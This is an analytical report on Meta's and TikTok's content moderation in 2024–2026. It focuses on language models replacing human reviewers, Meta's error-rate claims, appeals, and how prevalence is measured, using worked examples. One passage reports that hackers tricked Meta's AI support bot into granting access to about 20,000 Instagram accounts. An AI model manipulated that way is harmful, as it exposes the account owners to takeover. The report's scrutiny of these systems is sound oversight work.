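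User reports reveal some of the violations that software missed. According to TikTok's *DSA Transparency report*, people in the EU reported about 63,000 different pieces of content as illegal in the last quarter of 2023, and TikTok acted on an estimated 38%, or 24,000. In the first half of 2024, they reported about 100,000, and TikTok acted on 29%, or 29,000. That is about 14,500 a quarter, down from 24,000, but both periods precede the cuts. The number TikTok acts on also depends on how easily people can report content and how strictly TikTok judges the reports.

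Researchers can study many more of TikTok's decisions through the EU's public database. *TikTok, child safety, and the Digital Services Act* (Mutu and Pătraș, 2026) analysed 11.6 million entries from four points in 2024 and 2025 to see how the company protects minors from harmful material. The database lists only the actions TikTok took, so it can't show what the company missed.

To measure missed violations, people outside TikTok would have to label large random samples of videos still online, ideally from before and after the cuts. If 0.5% of the videos left up broke a rule, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 violations. Two samples of that size could reveal a doubling, but an increase from about 50 to 60 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

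## Meta in 2026: language models in place of human reviewers

At Meta, language models now make many of the decisions that human reviewers used to make. A classifier can still send a post with an uncertain score to the review queue, where a language model checks it against the written rule and decides. Fewer people work on that queue than before. In 2020, by contrast, YouTube let software remove videos with uncertain scores without human review.

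Lower review costs also make more posts worth reviewing. With the costs used earlier and human reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the review band ran from 0.11 to 0.73. If a language model is just as accurate and costs almost nothing per post, the band widens to 0.05–0.82. A platform could then review more posts with hardly any human reviewers. The benefit is smaller if the model and the classifier misjudge the same posts, because the model then corrects fewer of the classifier's errors.

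### From clearing queues to making decisions

In May 2025 Meta reported that it had begun training language models on its Community Standards, and that the models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it didn't name. Meta was also using the models to take posts out of the review queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. That left reviewers more time for posts that were more likely to break them.

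In this first use, the model's only possible mistake is to leave up a post that breaks the rule. Suppose it clears 3,000 of the 10,000 posts in the invented review band, and 60 of those 3,000 are violations. Those 60 stay up. Reviewers have 30% less to read, and 85% of what they read is now a violation, up from 60%. A model that can also remove queued posts can take down harmless ones by mistake.

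By December 2025 Meta was testing much more advanced models. In one test they beat both its automated systems and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. The company expected to switch to such models "over the next few years" and to need less human review in areas that were easy to automate.

### The March 2026 plan

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. AI systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. Meta would switch to "AI-first enforcement" only after the technology had consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of its tests.

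Most of the early results compare what the new systems and the review teams caught. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no existing team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.

These results probably reflect both better judgement and a wider search. If the model and the reviewers had judged the same solicitation posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations. More likely, the model also screened posts that never reached a reviewer. That wider search benefits users, but it's weak evidence that a model judges a queued post better than a person does. Meta attributed only the smallest result to broader testing, a 7% cut in views of ads with scams and other serious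 violations by a system that had spotted a fake shopping site.

Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures don't measure accuracy, and they don't show how many languages Meta added, because the first counts people rather than languages.

Meta reserved some decisions for people, including reports to law enforcement and the final say on appeals over disabled accounts. It made no such promise about appeals over a single removed post. If the model that removed a post also judges the appeal, it will tend to repeat its original decision. Of 1,000 appeals against wrongful removals, a human reviewer who is right 90% of the time would grant 900, while a model that reverses itself in a fifth of these cases would grant 200. The overturn rate would fall, which could look like an improvement.

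The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They said the change could reduce wrongful removals, limit reviewers' exposure to terrible material and improve moderation in languages with few resources. They asked Meta to gather more data during the change, publish its findings and accept independent oversight.

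### Half of all review requests

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta expected them to handle nine in ten requests for certain content types by the end of the year. Informants said the main aim was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI by saving billions of dollars. Meta denied this and said it was pursuing better quality.

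*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents a 90% target for review requests as a share of staff in its headline. The two shares can differ greatly. If models take 90% of requests and each remaining request takes a person three times as long as the average, 30% of the old workload is left. People also still have to evaluate the models, and the target applied only to some content types.

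Accounts of the Financial Times article disagree about when models began making half of the decisions. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this to 2025, while heise and Hutchinson describe it as the situation in June 2026. The earlier date fits poorly with Meta's statement in December 2025 that its newest models were still in testing. It could be right if the half includes posts that older models had cleared from the queue, in which case many of the decisions were to leave a post up. The later date needs no such assumption and seems a little more likely, but these accounts aren't enough to settle the question.

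Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to Muse Spark, a model from its own Superintelligence Labs. Even a better model can make existing thresholds unreliable. Suppose a platform sends a post to a person whenever the model is less than 90% confident. If the old model was right 90% of the time at 90% confidence and the new one only 80%, the same threshold lets through twice as many mistakes at that confidence level. The platform has to recalibrate the new model on labelled posts before it can rely on the old threshold.

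### Testing the claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta told the Financial Times that its language models as a whole made 13% fewer errors on average than people and found 10% more violations. It gave the Guardian the same figures in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement, in which Meta compares mistakes "when enforcing against violating content" and attributes the figures to "the latest tests". Either new tests had produced identical results or the figures were at least five months old, in which case they may describe models that Meta has since replaced.

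As Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out, the public accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and nobody independent has verified them. The definition of a mistake matters a great deal. Take the 10,000 posts in the invented review band, where reviewers who are right 90% of the time remove 5,400 of the 6,000 violations and 400 of the 4,000 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 5,940. How many harmless posts it removes depends on what fell by 13%:

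| What fell by 13% | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Human reviewers, for comparison) | 5,400 | 400 | 93.1% |
| The number of wrongful removals | 5,940 | 348 | 94.5% |
| The share of removals that were wrong | 5,940 | 379 | 94.0% |
| All wrong decisions, including missed violations | 5,940 | 810 | 88.0% |

By the last definition, a model could wrongly remove twice as many posts as people do and still make 13% fewer mistakes, because it misses so few violations. Meta usually means wrongful removals when it writes about mistakes, so one of the two middle definitions is more likely. If Meta published both error rates, readers could tell which definition it used.

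The 10% figure also implies that the reviewers missed at least 9% of violations, provided that they and the models judged the same posts, since there must have been at least as many violations as the models found. If the models searched more posts than the reviewers did, that conclusion doesn't hold, and the 10% may partly reflect how much more they could read.

Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which suggests that the reviewers' decisions served as the correct answers. The models have also learned from past human decisions, including, according to heise, decisions on appeals. Suppose experienced reviewers habitually remove posts in which people use a slur about themselves, although the rules allow it. A model that had learned to do the same would score perfectly on those posts, while one that applied the rule correctly would score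 zero.

Meta's published precision can't confirm the claim, because human reviewers make only a small share of removal decisions. In the EU, software made 81% of Facebook's removals in the first half of 2025. Suppose that people made the other 19%, that software and people both had an error rate of 9%, and that language models then took over half of the people's share. The overall error rate would fall to 8.9% if the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people, and rise to 9.4% if they made 50% more. Meta would report precision of about 91% in either case.

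### How an average gain can hide a loss

A few large languages could account for the whole 13% drop in mistakes, even if mistakes rose in smaller languages. Suppose that human reviewers make 10,000 mistakes, 9,000 in larger languages and 1,000 in smaller ones, and that language models reduce the total by 13%, to 8,700. If mistakes in the larger languages fall by 20%, to 7,200, the other 1,500 must be in the smaller languages, a rise of 50%. The next table gives the change in smaller languages for several such combinations, each with an overall drop of 13%.

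| Change in larger languages | Change in smaller languages, if they had 5% of reviewers' mistakes | Change in smaller languages, if they had 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −13% | −13% | −13% |
| −15% | +25% | +5% |
| −20% | +120% | +50% |
| −25% | +215% | +95% |

The fewer mistakes a group of languages contributes to the total, the worse its results can get without affecting the average. The average can also hide differences between kinds of violation. If Meta took a simple average over five policy areas, and mistakes in one fell by 60%, as they did in the solicitation test, mistakes in the other four would need to fall by an average of only 1.25% to give a 13% reduction overall.

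Even so, language models may not be worse than human reviewers in small languages, where there may be very few reviewers. A mediocre model may well be an improvement if a Maltese post would otherwise wait for Meta's only Maltese-speaking moderator, or if someone would judge it from a machine translation.

Meta could rule out large losses of accuracy in individual languages without much work. If reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts in a language, a test on about 700 posts would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Testing 80 languages would take about 55,000 posts, which 110 reviewers could read in a day at 500 posts each. Agreeing on the correct answers would take longer, since several people should judge each post. Confirming a 13% improvement in a single language would take nearly 8,000 posts. Meta may already have results by language, and even rough ones would be enough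 to address the most serious concern, a large loss of accuracy in some languages.

Independent research can't yet provide the missing evidence. Hu tested models much weaker than the ones Meta is likely to use, while Bachar and colleagues mainly studied which decisions a person should check. Neither study compared current models with working moderators, language by language.

MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board tested models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests to criticize repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests to criticize more democratic ones. The study tested what the models would write, not how they moderate, and a model that refuses to write criticism of a government may still correctly leave up a post that contains it. But if the reluctance carries over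 to moderation, wrongful removals of political speech would be most common in the countries where people already risk the most by publishing it.

### Staff cuts and staff accounts

Contractors lost work first, as Meta let agreements with outside companies expire. Meta then laid off about 10% of its own employees in May 2026. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes a Reuters investigation into an internal plan to let AI do much of the daily work, which would have shrunk many teams by 60%. Hours before the May layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg backed away from the larger plan, and Meta stopped preparing a second round for November. Gergely writes that some teams still shrank by 30–40%. These figures are for the whole company, not for moderators specifically.

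On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from people inside Meta who described moderation by "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two thirds, and Infobae gives the same figures. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had half or two thirds of their staff left, which would mean cuts of half or one third. One employee had tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

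The employees said that the systems often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. Getting a mistake corrected had become much harder, even for users who knew someone at the company. In June, one insider had told the Financial Times that the models were removing harmless posts or quietly hiding them, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

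Anonymous employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs aren't neutral observers, and their accounts don't include an error rate. But their accounts and Meta's figures could both be true, since results can improve on average and still be poor outside English. Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on politics were "baseless". It repeated its test results and said that people could appeal. As quoted, the reply doesn't address the complaint about languages or the difficulty of reaching a person.

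Employees also argued that a fault affects more people when software acts so quickly. A model can make fewer mistakes on average than a team of reviewers and still do more damage when it goes wrong, because its mistakes aren't independent. Suppose a harmless new slang phrase appears in 10,000 posts a day. If 15% of reviewers misread it and they share the posts evenly, they remove 1,500 posts a day. A model that misreads it may remove nearly all 10,000 every day until someone notices. But engineers can then correct the model once, whereas a manager would have to retrain every reviewer who misread the phrase.

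Missed violations get less attention in these accounts. Harrison Dupré adds that Futurism had found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta left up even after users reported them. These are individual cases, and it isn't clear whether a person or a model reviewed the reports.

### What the count of 657 cases measures

Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first six months of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* treats all of them as account takedowns on Meta. Infobae reports that they came from 44 countries and covered all platforms, and that 514 of them (78%) were on Meta's platforms. The group recorded 210 cases on Meta in all of 2025, so the monthly rate there rose nearly fivefold. Counting all 657 incidents as Meta cases would wrongly put the increase at more than sixfold.

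The count includes only incidents that reached one organisation, which becomes better known as it publishes more, so a fivefold rise in recorded cases needn't mean a fivefold rise in mistakes. Cases recorded by 7amleh, a group that documents violations against Palestinians online, fell sharply in June 2026, but its *Quarterly Report April* (2026) suggests that users may simply have reported less.

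Meta's precision on Facebook stayed at about 90–91% between late 2025 and mid-2026, so wrongful removals there can't have risen fivefold unless total removals did too. This argument is weaker for accounts, because the precision figures describe removed content. A small number of wrongly disabled accounts would hardly affect them, though losing an account is far worse than losing a post. 7amleh's figures for April to June, which cover several platforms, include 110 suspended or restricted accounts and 21 removed posts. The same report lists 252 cases of hate speech, so the group also received many complaints about content that platforms had left up.

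Repro Uncensored's data on appeals are more worrying than its totals. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 have a documented answer, and it isn't known whether people or software wrote those answers. In some of the other 198 cases, the person may have received an answer without telling the group.

In March, before the Guardian's report, Meta announced that the Oversight Board would for the first time examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts. On 4 June 2026 the Board recommended clearer explanations for people who lose their accounts and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases. The amount of human review would depend on how Meta identifies difficult cases. If it sends reviewers only the cases in which a model has low confidence, they will see very few from a model that makes mistakes with high confidence.

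Meta's March plan also gave software a larger role in user support. Its new AI support assistant can explain why a post was removed, describe the appeal options and reset passwords. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The break-in doesn't measure how well models moderate posts, but some users may now have lost an account because of a software error and be unable to complain to a person.

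### Fewer human labels

Reviewers' decisions also supply the labels for training and checking models. When models handle half of all review requests, reviewers produce about half as many new labels in their ordinary work, and when models handle 90%, reviewers produce about a tenth as many.

Language models need fewer labels than older classifiers. When a rule changes, engineers can rewrite the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new examples, and a model may recognise slang from its general training data. Accuracy may therefore decline more slowly than Facebook feared in 2020. But someone still has to check whether the model applied the new rule correctly. If Meta instead uses the model's decisions as labels to train the next model, that model can repeat the same mistakes.

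The remaining human decisions aren't typical either. If people mostly review appeals and difficult cases, their labels cover few of the posts that a model confidently but wrongly left up. Where few people appeal, as may be the case in some languages with few speakers, appeal decisions provide little training data.

Regular random checks would help with both problems. If a model makes a million decisions a month in one language and people check 1% of them, the 10,000 labels are enough to estimate an error rate of 8% to within about half a percentage point. In a language with 10,000 decisions a month, checking 1% gives only 100 labels, and the margin of error grows to about five points. Smaller languages therefore need a much higher percentage of decisions checked, though they have the fewest people available to check them.

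### Measuring prevalence with AI

The main appeal of measuring prevalence with AI, as Meta planned in March 2026, is a larger sample. A person can label perhaps 500 posts a day, while a model can label millions. A sample that large would give a usable estimate for violations so rare that Meta now publishes only an upper limit.

For rare violations, though, even a very accurate labeller can be badly wrong about prevalence. Let s be the share of violating views that the labeller recognises and f the share of harmless views that it wrongly labels as violating. Then

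measured prevalence = s × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose 0.10% of views are of violating content, and the labeller flags 90% of those views but also wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, or one in 2,000. Measured prevalence is then 0.14%, which is 40% too high. Analysts can correct for this if they know both rates, but to find them they need people to label a sample too.

If the enforcing and labelling models miss the same kinds of violation, the figure can be distorted even more. Suppose 1,000 posts break a rule, and a language model removes 900 and classifies the other 100 as harmless. People who recognise 90% of violations would find 90 of those 100. A similar model might find only 20. If all the posts drew the same number of views, switching from human labels to the model's would cut measured prevalence by more than three quarters, with no change in what users saw.

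Meta has credited language models with only one improvement in prevalence, the fall in nudity on Facebook, and that fall may be overstated. Meta didn't state in its summary of the results whether people or software labelled the samples. If software did, it may have missed some of the same images as the enforcement models. Measured prevalence of violent content rose at the same time, so the software wasn't missing more of every kind of content, but it could still have missed more nudity. People could check this by labelling a random part of the same sample without seeing the software's labels.
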